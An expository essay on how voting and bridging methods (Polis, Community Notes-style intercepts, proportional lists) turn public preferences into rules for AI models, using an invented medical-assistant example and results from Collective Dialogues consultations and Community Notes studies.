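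People can also exaggerate. On a scale from −10 to 10, anyone can turn a 3 into a 10 without giving anything up. If everyone does this, the ratings are no more informative than yes-or-no votes, and if only some people do, they gain influence at the expense of those who answer honestly. People have little reason to exaggerate in a research survey, but they would have one if the ratings decided the rules. Voting tokens help because spending them on one rule leaves fewer for the rest. However, someone who cares mildly about one rule and not at all about the others loses nothing by spending every token on it. The method in *Generative Social Choice* avoids part of this problem because no rating can make one person count as two towards the size of a group. For the same reason, it cannot help a group that is too small.

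The most serious objection to this view is that some strongly held demands would harm other people. In the CoVal survey, one request came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. Under one criterion, the assistant would have helped as long as its advice stayed within the law. That criterion's average rating was negative, so meeting it counted against an answer. Under a purely proportional method, a large enough group of supporters could have had it included. Hitzig and colleagues warn that using their scores as a target without safeguards could amplify biased or harmful criteria.

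Strong feelings can show that a rule matters to the people who want it, but not that others should accept the harm it may do them. A parent who refuses a transfusion for a child may feel as strongly as an adult who refuses their own, but the adult mainly risks their own life, while the parent risks the child's. Bridging does not solve this, because people on opposite sides can share a prejudice. Any of these methods would need a separate check for harm. Konya and colleagues compared their clauses with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Living constitutions* places commitments based on human rights among the settled provisions, so a majority or a determined minority would have to work within them.

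## How each scoring rule treats the same small groups

In an invented example, 1,000 people vote on five proposed rules for an AI assistant that answers medical questions. Segment A is the 800 who live in cities, and segment B is the 200 who live in the countryside. A tenth of each segment, 80 people in A and 20 in B, are objectors, who oppose every restriction on an assistant's answers. They resemble the small group that, according to OpenAI, the Collective Dialogues team found in each of its sessions.

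The five rules and their support are:

- **S1, cite sources:** 80% in every group, including the objectors.
- **S2, refuse to diagnose:** 90% of the other 900 people and none of the objectors.
- **S3, never refuse a question:** 15% of the other 900 and all of the objectors.
- **S4, always add advice for people who live far from a clinic:** 40% in the cities and 95% in the countryside.
- **S5, assume that the user can see a doctor the same day:** 85% in the cities and 30% in the countryside.

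People's views on restrictions don't affect their votes on S4 and S5. Everyone votes on all five rules, so there are no missing votes to predict.

| Rule | Overall approval | Max-min over A and B | Polis, clusters by dispute | Polis, clusters A and B | Intercept, scale by dispute | Intercept, scale by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, cite sources | 80% | 80% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
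| S2, refuse to diagnose | 81% | 81% | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| S3, never refuse | 23.5% | 23.5% | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.575 | 0.235 |
| S4, far from a clinic | 51% | 40% | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.675 |
| S5, same-day doctor | 74% | 30% | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.575 |

"By dispute" means the software separates the objectors from the other 900. The Polis columns show group-informed consensus, including the imaginary votes that Small and colleagues add to each cluster. Those votes have more effect on a cluster of 100, which is why S1 scores 0.63 in one column and 0.64 in the other. The intercepts are simplified versions of the Community Notes measure that Aligned uses. Each is the midpoint between the two sides' average levels of support.

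### A group has to be recognised before it can block a rule

For S1, S2 and S3, max-min bridging agreement equals overall approval, because the objectors make up a tenth of each segment. The rule against diagnosing has the highest max-min score of the five, although 100 people unanimously reject it. Konya and colleagues say that choosing by this score roughly amounts to choosing responses with high agreement and low polarisation. They measure polarisation as the gap between the most and least supportive segments, which is zero for S2.

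When Polis puts the objectors in a cluster of their own, S2 falls from first place to last, although the votes are the same in both Polis columns. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. The intercept also puts S2 last if its scale follows the dispute, but S2 still scores 0.45, far from zero. In this simplified version, even unanimous opposition from one side can at most halve the other side's support, so the objectors have less power to block a statement than they do under Polis.

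Protecting the objectors can harm rural residents. If only two rules can be chosen, overall approval, max-min and both scores that separate A from B select S1 and S2. The two scores that follow the dispute replace S2 with S5, which only 30% of rural residents support. Under these scores, S5 counts as unifying because the objectors and everyone else support it equally. The scores that separate A from B rank S5 below S4, but they don't penalize S2.

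S3, the rule the objectors want, does not come first in any column. It ranks highest, in third place, under the intercept that follows the dispute, where the unanimous support of 100 people counts as much as the 15% support among the other 900. A small group that is recognized can lower the ranking of a rule it rejects, but it can do much less to raise a rule that nearly everyone else rejects.

### Which divide would the software find?

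On Polis and Aligned, the votes determine which divide counts. For each statement, a divide adds $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variation in the votes, where *p* is one side's share of the participants and *d* is the gap in support. The dispute over restrictions affects S2 and S3, and the divide between city and countryside affects S4 and S5:

$$0.09 \times (0.90^2 + 0.85^2) \approx 0.138, \qquad 0.16 \times (0.55^2 + 0.55^2) \approx 0.097.$$

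The dispute over restrictions creates more variation than the divide between city and countryside because the disagreement is sharper, even though there are only half as many objectors as rural residents. In a long consultation with equal numbers of these four kinds of statement, the dispute would be the main divide. But if participants wrote three statements about access to doctors for every two about restrictions, the main divide would be between city and countryside. People who wanted to discuss clinics could therefore weaken the objectors' protection without meaning to. Aligned's scale can show only one of these divides, though Polis's map might show both.

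The intercepts in the table also rest on the assumption that zero lies halfway between the two sides. A real fit estimates positions from the votes, so its numbers would differ, and zero could lie closer to the larger side. If zero were three times as far from the objectors as from everyone else, S2's intercept would rise from 0.45 to 0.675, and S3's would fall from 0.575 to about 0.36. The objectors would then have half the influence that the simplified calculation gives them.

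The original version of Community Notes could remove such people from the calculation. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) explain that the software fitted the model once, gave notes provisional labels and checked each rater's early ratings against them. It dropped raters who matched fewer than 66% of the labels, then fitted the model again. This filter and a similar one for authors removed about half of the raters.

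The filter was meant to keep careless or hostile raters from influencing the result, but it cannot distinguish careless raters from principled dissenters. Suppose the first fit did not detect the dispute and labelled S1 and S2 helpful and S3 unhelpful. The ratings of an objector who approved of S1 would match only one of the three labels, so the software would discard them. The second fit would then include hardly any opposition to S2. Aligned's code has no such filter.

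A single scale can also hide what a group needs. 95% of rural residents want S4, but on the scale that follows the dispute it has an intercept of 0.51 and leans to neither side, so it looks like a rule that leaves everyone lukewarm. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found a similar loss of information in Community Notes. They fitted the model with one scale and with two, and interpreted the first scale as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions. Adding the second scale reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by about 6%, while adding a third reduced it by only 0.3%.

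Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most division on it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Their intercepts were low with one scale or two, so adding the second scale would not have been enough to publish them. But it would have shown that people at one end of that scale found them helpful, and a rule for choosing notes could use that information.

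### When both divides count

Organisers could recognise both small groups. On Remesh, they could ask participants at the start whether they oppose all restrictions, then score the objectors and the other 900 as segments alongside A and B. Polis could form four clusters, one for each combination of residence and opinion. Aligned could use two scales.

| Rule | Max-min, with the dispute added | Polis, four clusters | Intercept, two scales |
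|---|---|---|---|
| S1, cite sources | 80% | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| S2, refuse to diagnose | 0% | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| S3, never refuse | 15% | 0.02 | 0.575 |
| S4, far from a clinic | 40% | 0.14 | 0.675 |
| S5, same-day doctor | 30% | 0.07 | 0.575 |

Both groups now keep the rule they reject low in the ranking, and S4, the rule that rural residents need, comes second in every column. But only 40% of city residents support S4, and it ranks second only because the rules below it did worse. A list with a minimum score would probably exclude it, and only S1 would pass the 66% minimum that Konya's team set in 2024.

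Andreou and Sirivianos leave open how a system with two scales should choose. It could require agreement across both divides, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which is more permissive. Suppose agreement means at least 60% support on each side. If agreement across both divides is required, only S1 passes. If agreement across either divide is enough, so do S2 and S5, the two rules that a small group mostly does not want. S3 and S4 fail in both cases.

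Deciding which groups to recognise is therefore a political choice as well as a technical one. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, had to make this choice before their dialogue between Israelis and Palestinians. They treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third group, because some of them may not fully identify with either side and a two-way division could have marginalised them. The organisers could anticipate that group from its history, but organisers of a consultation on AI may not know that a group of objectors exists until participants have voted.

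### When a block is enough

How much a group gains by keeping a rule off the list depends on what the assistant does without that rule. If the assistant would otherwise answer freely, keeping S2 out gives the objectors what they want on diagnosis. But if the company has already told it not to diagnose, doing so changes nothing, and the objectors need S3 or a similar rule. Similarly, the rural residents may stop the assistant from assuming that a doctor is nearby by keeping S5's score low, but only S4 would make it give advice to people who live far from one.

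The block may also disappear when organisers have to decide without a consensus. Konya and colleagues suggest that organisers could then keep bridging for the discussion and use simple approval only to rank the final clauses. In the example, S2 would then win with 81%. The objectors would have influenced the discussion but would have no protection in the final ranking, where it mattered most to them.

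Blocking a rule can harm another group that depends on it. Suppose the objectors all reject S4 because they dislike any compulsory content in an answer, and everyone else votes as before. If Polis gives the objectors their own cluster, the score of S4 falls from 0.26 to less than 0.01, even though 171 of the 180 other rural residents still want the rule. S4 would add a few lines of text to the objectors' answers, while a rural patient might need the advice in an emergency. The objectors' votes against S4 count in exactly the same way as their votes against S2, which would deny them an answer.

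A block is easiest to justify when the rule would restrict the people who reject it and nobody else relies on it. It is hardest to justify when the rule would only slightly inconvenience them and would meet a serious need for other people. None of the scores can distinguish these cases, because they contain no information about who bears the consequences. Someone would have to review the blocked rules to determine that.

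Separate dialogues could show what each group wants before a joint score discards it. Rural residents voting alone would put S4 first with 95%, and the objectors voting alone would put S3 first with 100%. In the Israeli–Palestinian project, each of the three sides held its own dialogue before the joint one, and participants named their "red lines", acts they would not commit themselves or would not accept from the other side.

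The project also shows how discussion can narrow a block. One red line from the dialogue with Israeli Jews was justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed it, some worried that it would also stop people from explaining why the attack happened. The group concluded that the red line covered claims that the attack was morally right, but not neutral accounts of its causes. The two sides in the medical example might likewise agree that the assistant may list possible causes of a symptom but should not present one as certain. A low score for S2 would show the need for a new version, which people would have to write.

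### A list of ten rules, shared in proportion

Proportional methods instead give groups a claim to places on the list. The 100 objectors are just enough to claim a place on a list of ten, and nobody has to identify them beforehand. Hafid and colleagues point out that bridging by segments requires sensitive information, such as political leanings, and depends on the quality of that information.

Plain justified representation still does not guarantee the objectors S3. Suppose the list contains S1 and S2, and that people's votes on the two are unrelated except that all the objectors reject S2. 80 of the objectors approve of S1, which leaves 20 who approve of neither rule. Among the other 900 people, a fifth reject S1 and a tenth of those also reject S2, which adds 18. These 38 people are too few to claim a place on the list, so the condition is met and the other eight places can go to any rules.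 The list can therefore leave out S3, which all the objectors want, even though it includes S2, which they all reject. Revel and colleagues concede that the condition may seem minimal, because a whole group counts as represented if one member approves of a rule on the list.

The balanced version, which here matches 100 people to each statement, may not help either if people vote only yes or no. Suppose the other nine rules are restrictions like S2. The organisers can match the 80 objectors who approve of S1 to that rule. They have to match the remaining 20 to restrictions those people reject, but 20 people are too few for a claim, and most of the other participants can be matched to a restriction they approve of. A list of one popular rule and nine restrictions therefore passes.

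Graded ratings change this result. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 3, every objector gives S3 a 3 and S1 at most a 2. The list of S1 and nine restrictions would then fail, because all 100 objectors rate S1 below S3 and they are numerous enough for a place. The approval of 80 objectors for S1 no longer cancels their claim, because the ratings now record that they prefer S3. Rural residents would benefit as well. If the 190 who support S4 all gave it a 3 and rated every rule on the list lower, the list would also fail for leaving out S4.

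The objectors, however, have exactly as many people as their claim needs. If one of them also gave a 3 to a rule on the list and the organisers matched that person to it, only 99 would be left. With nine places instead of ten, a claim would need 112 people. Some of the 135 other supporters of S3 might make up the difference, but only if they also rated it at 3 and were matched to a statement they liked less.

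Having a statement on the list may not get the objectors the assistant they want either. A proportional list can contain both S2 and S3, but an assistant cannot refuse to diagnose and also never refuse. The participants may not have faced this conflict, since at least 45 of the 900 people who are not objectors must have approved of both statements (810 approved of S2 and 135 of S3).

### If the objectors cared twice as much

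Suppose the 100 objectors came to feel twice as strongly about restrictions but still approved of the same rules. Their votes would still be 100 to none for S3 and 100 to none against S2. Every score in both tables is calculated from such counts, so none would change.

Collecting more detailed answers does not solve this if the score discards the detail. In the final vote of the Israeli–Palestinian project, participants could choose "agree" or "strongly agree", but Konya and colleagues counted the two alike when they calculated the minimum agreement. A statement that everyone mildly accepted would therefore have scored the same as one that everyone strongly supported.

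If the organisers counted each objector's vote twice, overall approval of S2 would fall from 81% to 73.6%, moving it from first place to third, just behind S5 at 74%. Approval of S3 would rise only from 23.5% to 30.5%. For S3 to overtake S1, each objector would have to count as about 30 people. Extra weight for strong feelings therefore lets this group lower S2's rank at a much smaller weight than it needs to raise S3 above S1.

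If the objectors had their own cluster, giving them double votes would barely change the Polis score. Two hundred votes out of 200 is the same rate as 100 out of 100, so only the effect of the imaginary votes would change slightly. A separate cluster already gives the objectors' unanimity its full effect, so strength of feeling could add something only where the score doesn't separate them from everyone else.

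Konya and colleagues also asked participants to rank the final statements, because people who accept all of them may not find them equally important. One of their measures gives a statement 1 point for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on, then averages the points, giving each side equal weight. In the medical example, suppose the objectors rank S3 first, S1 second and S2 last, while everyone else ranks S2 first, S1 second and S3 last. If the two sides are the objectors and everyone else, S2 and S3 tie at 0.6 and S1 gets 0.5, so S1, which most people on both sides can accept, scores lower than the two statements that divide them. If the sides are instead city and countryside, S3 gets only 0.28.

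The project avoided this danger by ranking only statements it had already selected for their support across groups. Even in a ranking, an objector who puts S3 first cannot move it higher by caring twice as much.

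## What the trials and Community Notes show

The Collective Dialogues team ran its whole process three times in 2023, so there are real votes on rules that a bridging score helped to select. Each two-week run ended with a vote by about 1,000 Americans on the finished policy. Konya and colleagues report these results:

| Policy | Overall support | Least supportive segment | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
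|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | 78% | 72% | 74% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | 85% | 79% | 77% |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% | 87% | 76% | 72% |

The team chose vaccines as a stress test because the subject divides Americans politically. Democrats and Republicans were still 15 points apart on the finished policy, but nearly three quarters of Republicans supported it. On medical advice, four segments tied for the lowest support: women, Black participants, people without a religion, and people with no more than a high school education. Small differences between segments mean little, because when support is around 70%, the margin of error is about 9 points for a segment of 100 people, the smallest size the team allowed.

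Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%. The least popular clause, in the medical policy, tells the assistant to share research from trusted sources but not to diagnose or advise on treatment. A doctor's suggested ranking of medical sources had 64% support. Only four of the medical policy's eleven clauses had more than 75% support, the level the team required of each objective a year later.

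The participants had also just spent time studying the policy. The team measured their support for it before and after they judged its separate clauses, and support rose every time. Reading the details may have reassured people. Those who had approved most of the clauses may also have felt awkward about rejecting the whole policy.

### The people who said no

According to OpenAI, a small group in every session thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions. Majority voting overrode them. OpenAI does not give the group's size, but in the final vote on the war policy, 94% supported a clause against revealing information that could put individuals at risk. If the objectors rejected every restriction in that vote, they made up at most 6% of the sample.

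Every segment gave the war policy at least 75% support, so its opponents were evidently not a majority in any segment, and scoring by segment could do little to represent their views.

The team found a larger disagreement when it compared support for the medical policy with people's attitudes to AI. The first column of figures comes from a 2023 Pew Research Center survey.

| Attitude to AI | US public | Team's sample | Support the policy | Unsure | Oppose it |
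|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly excited | 10% | 31% | 87% | 8% | 5% |
| Evenly balanced | 36% | 43% | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Mainly worried | 52% | 26% | 54% | 19% | 27% |

The sample had three times the general public's share of enthusiasts and half its share of worried people. If it had matched the proportions in Pew's survey, support would have been about 66% instead of 75%. Konya and colleagues say the true figure could be up to 10 points lower than they measured. Their estimate assumes that Pew's survey was accurate, that opinion had not changed since, and that nothing else about the sample needed correcting.

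The team did not include attitude to AI among the segments for its bridging score. If it had, the lowest figure for the medical policy would have been 54% instead of 70%. The group with the 54% figure made up a quarter of the sample, about 250 people, so its result is unlikely to be noise. It included more than half of those who opposed the policy.

The worried participants may have distrusted AI enough to prefer an assistant that gives no medical information at all, while the opponents of restrictions wanted it to answer everything. A "no" to the policy could have come from either group, so it is unclear which changes would have won more support.

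### What the three runs leave untested

The team did not test whether the bridging score made a difference. That would have required building a second policy from the same answers, ranked by total approval, and holding a vote on it too. The two rankings differ mainly on answers that are popular overall but unpopular in some segment. If a dialogue produces few such answers, ranking by total approval might lead to much the same policy with much the same support.

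The team published its code and data, so other researchers could check how far the two lists of answers overlap. Measuring the effect on support for the finished rules would require new votes. Energize AI reports 93% support for Aligned's constitution, but this figure does not measure that effect, because it too covers only the guidelines that its method selected.

The organisers and experts also changed the text between the ranking and the vote, which may have raised support for some clauses and lowered it for others. The final percentages therefore reflect the whole process, including the organisers' judgement.

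The final vote did not measure intensity either, so the published percentages cannot show how strongly the objectors felt. OpenAI's summary describes their feelings as strong.

The comparison with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights offers only limited reassurance about small groups. GPT-4 found no conflicts, but it classified between 73% and 87% of the pairs of clauses and rights as unrelated. The comparison also covered only the text of the rules, not their effects on users.

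### Agreement on aims, with rules left to experts

Konya and colleagues used the bridging score again in their 2024 consultation on mental health, but changed what the public voted on. They argue that people's opinions of a rule reflect both their values and their predictions about its effects. Two people may both want an assistant to keep a distressed user safe, yet disagree about a rule because one expects it to help and the other expects it to backfire. The public therefore voted only on objectives, meaning outcomes to achieve or avoid and values to respect. Seven mental health experts helped write the rules for meeting those objectives.

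The team produced three sets of objectives, for general questions, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. Overall support ranged from 96% to 98%, and support in the least favourable segment ranged from 92% to 96%. The segments now also divided people by how excited they were about AI, which the 2023 score had not done.

Konya and colleagues contrast this with 76% support for an earlier policy on mental health, and suggest that separating values from predictions explains the improvement. However, the 76% appears to be for a single clause of the 2023 medical policy, on how to respond to a user in crisis. The team had also begun to discard items with too little support. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of asking about objectives, though people plausibly agree more easily on aims than on means.

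The new method disadvantages people who oppose restrictions. They may agree with the aim of protecting a user in danger but reject a rule that makes the assistant withhold an answer. The public did not vote on the rules, so the results could not include this objection.

The experts assessed each rule against every objective, and the team subtracted the share who expected the rule to do harm from the share who expected it to help. The average score was 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. If no expert had expected harm, that average would mean that about a third expected a typical rule to help with a typical objective and the rest expected no effect. The aims had near-unanimous support, but these scores do not show the same support for the rules.

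### Agreement across a war

Between April and July 2024, Konya and colleagues applied the method to a much deeper divide. They worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, to look for common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues, with about 100 participants in all.

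The separate dialogues were meant to build enough trust for a joint one. The organisers compared what each side would not accept from the other with the limits the other had already set for itself. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians. The organisers found a related commitment from the other side for each side's top three demands.

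About 120 people then took part in the joint dialogue, in Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic and English. For statements that qualified through the Community Notes model instead of their minimum agreement, the team combined the factor *f* and the intercept *i*. It kept those for which the distance

$$\sqrt{f^2 + (i-2)^2}$$

was below a set limit. A statement comes closer to qualifying when it leans less to either side or when its intercept rises towards 2. A language model then combined the qualifying statements into a shorter list, which local experts reviewed before the participants voted.

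At least 90% of participants on every side agreed with each of five demands to world leaders, and at least 84% agreed with each of five messages to people in the region. Participants also ranked the messages. The team gave each side equal weight and counted the rankings by repeatedly removing the message with the fewest first-place rankings.

| Message to residents | Lowest agreement on any side | Place in the ranking |
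|---|---|---|
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace | 92% | 3 |
| Recognise both peoples' right of self-determination | 96% | 4 |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |

The message with the least agreement ranked second in importance, and the one with the most ranked fourth. Requiring 90% agreement would have removed the second-ranked message. The order of the top four is uncertain because they were close together on the team's other measure of preference. But the results show that how many people agree with a statement is a poor guide to its priority, even among people who accept the whole list.

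The project shows that the method can produce specific demands during a war, including a call for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. It does not show that the bridging scores were responsible, because, like the American trials, it had no comparison group. The organisers call it a case study, not research. The participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, which probably explains why agreement was higher across this divide than between American parties on vaccines.

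Konya and colleagues also published only some of the results, partly to prevent anyone from using them to disrupt peacebuilding. They gave no separate figures for the three sides. If a side had 40 members, 84% agreement would mean six or seven did not agree. Weighting the sides equally did not specially protect a minority within one of them.

### How often notes pass on X

Community Notes applies a bridging model to far more people than any of these consultations did. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the American think tank R Street, used records of about 1.4 million enrolled contributors and 35.5 million ratings. Most proposed notes never appear under a post. Soham De and colleagues reported in *Supernotes* (2024) that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had a note attached.

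Purnell's newer figures cover notes instead of posts. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 8.9% of the notes written by people and 18.0% of those written by AI systems, which it began allowing as writers in 2025. The rates for notes on political subjects were lower, at 5.7% for people and 15.8% for AI systems. Because one post can attract several notes, these figures do not show whether the share of posts without a note has changed.

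Some notes fail because too few people rate them. Others get enough ratings but not support from both sides. Purnell counted the two groups separately for notes written by AI systems. About 22,500 of the 31,500 notes remained undecided, and 7,040 of those needed more ratings. A filter had blocked the other 15,500 or so, nearly half of all the AI notes, because the early ratings split along ideological lines. Most raters may have liked a blocked note. The split can also arise because few people from the other side have rated the note, so a block does not always mean that side rejected it.

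A similar requirement for AI rules could produce a list with few rules on the most divisive subjects. The 2023 Remesh ranking had no pass mark, but with a fixed threshold such as Aligned's, every rule on such a subject might fail, and the developer would have to choose the assistant's behaviour without public guidance.

Careful wording may help some proposals win support from people who usually disagree. All the AI notes cited at least one source, compared with 88% of the human notes. Raters who found a note unhelpful called it argumentative or biased in 21% of cases for AI notes and 33% for human notes. But the AI systems also chose different posts to comment on, so Purnell's comparison cannot show how much the style of their notes mattered.

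Neutral language can remove one reason for rejecting a small group's proposal for an unusual rule, but it may not be enough if other people understand the proposal and still dislike it. AI note writers also had trouble judging when anyone wanted a correction. In about half of the "not helpful" ratings on their notes, the rater said the note was unnecessary. A group's rule could fail for the same reason, if people outside the group see no need for it.

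### When disagreement costs a rater influence

In September 2022, the platform began scoring contributors on their ratings of notes, raising the score when a rating matched its eventual verdict and lowering it when the two disagreed. New contributors needed a minimum score before they could write notes. The scoring discouraged careless ratings, but it also gave people a reason to guess the verdict instead of giving their own opinion.

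*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found changes consistent with that incentive. It used public records to estimate raters' positions on the hidden scale before and after the new rule. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that camp's average distance from the centre fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and the ratings their viewpoints would suggest fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial posts also attracted relatively fewer notes.

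These changes may have other causes. In late 2022, weeks after the new rule began, the platform renamed the programme and started showing notes publicly beneath posts. A rater's estimated position also depends on how everyone else rates. Alimohammadi and colleagues tried to account for newcomers by comparing them with earlier users, whose positions moved more in the expected direction. This supports their explanation, but they had no comparison group of raters unaffected by the rule.

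They propose judging raters by how predictable they are instead of how often they agree with the verdict. The software first fits a model of viewpoints and general appeal, much like the existing one. It then subtracts the predicted rating from the actual rating. For rater *u* and note *n*, the difference, or residual, is

$$e_{un} = r_{un} - \hat r_{un}.$$

In the second stage, the software measures how much each rater's residuals vary. The steadier they are, the more the rater counts:

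$$w_u = \frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}(e_{un})}.$$

Suppose one rater reliably dislikes notes from the other political camp. The model has learned this, so its predictions of that rater's ratings are off by only 0.1 in either direction. These errors have a variance of 0.01, which gives the rater a weight of 100. For a careless rater, the predictions are off by 0.5 in either direction, so the variance is 0.25 and the weight is 4. The first rater counts 25 times as much, even if the second matches the final verdict more often.

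In tests on Community Notes data, the method predicted unseen ratings better than Community Notes' own algorithm. It also removes the direct reward for agreeing with the majority, but it protects dissenters only if the model can predict their dissent.

In the invented medical example, if the model doesn't capture the objectors' dispute, it predicts average approval for each rule. An objector who approves of citing sources, rejects the ban on diagnosis and approves of never refusing a question would have residuals of 0.20, −0.81 and 0.77. After an adjustment for the person's general generosity, the variance of these residuals is about 0.42, compared with about 0.04 for someone who votes with the majority on all three rules. The majority voter would therefore count about ten times as much as the objector, so the new weights would further reduce the influence of a minority the model had already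 failed to capture.

### From factual notes to rules about values

Evidence from Community Notes applies only partly to rules for AI, because people are judging different things. On X, contributors rate whether a note is helpful. Konya and colleagues used the same mathematics in their peace project but applied it to votes of agreement. Someone may find a correction helpful even though it embarrasses their own side, but agreeing to a rule means accepting how an assistant will treat them and others.

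An outsider can also check a factual note against its sources, but has no similar way to check whether a set of rules expresses what the public wants. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a group's will has no form independent of the procedure for finding it. In their account, bridging assumes that a statement is representative if people who are otherwise unlike each other endorse it. The success of a factual note on X cannot confirm that assumption for a rule about values. Revel and Pénigaud want such results to guide public discussion, and warn against using them to make binding decisions.

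The case for giving steady raters more weight is also weaker for values than for factual notes. Someone whose votes on rules look erratic may be careless, as with factual notes, but may instead hold a consistent set of beliefs that few others share. In that case, giving them less influence would penalise an unusual outlook rather than poor judgement. A single consultation may also collect too few votes from each participant to distinguish carelessness from unusual beliefs.

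Still, rules contain factual predictions, as the mental health consultation showed. Whether a warning leads users to seek help is partly an empirical question, and people with different politics can check one another's claims about it. Community Notes is more relevant to that question than to whether an adult should be free to ignore the warning.

Consultations on rules also have more time than Community Notes, because a rule for an assistant rarely loses its value as quickly as a note does. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which notes attached within 12 hours reduced reposts by about half, while those attached after about 48 hours reduced them by less than 10%. If a proposal has support from only one side because the other side has hardly seen it, organisers can collect the missing votes before deciding whether to reject it.
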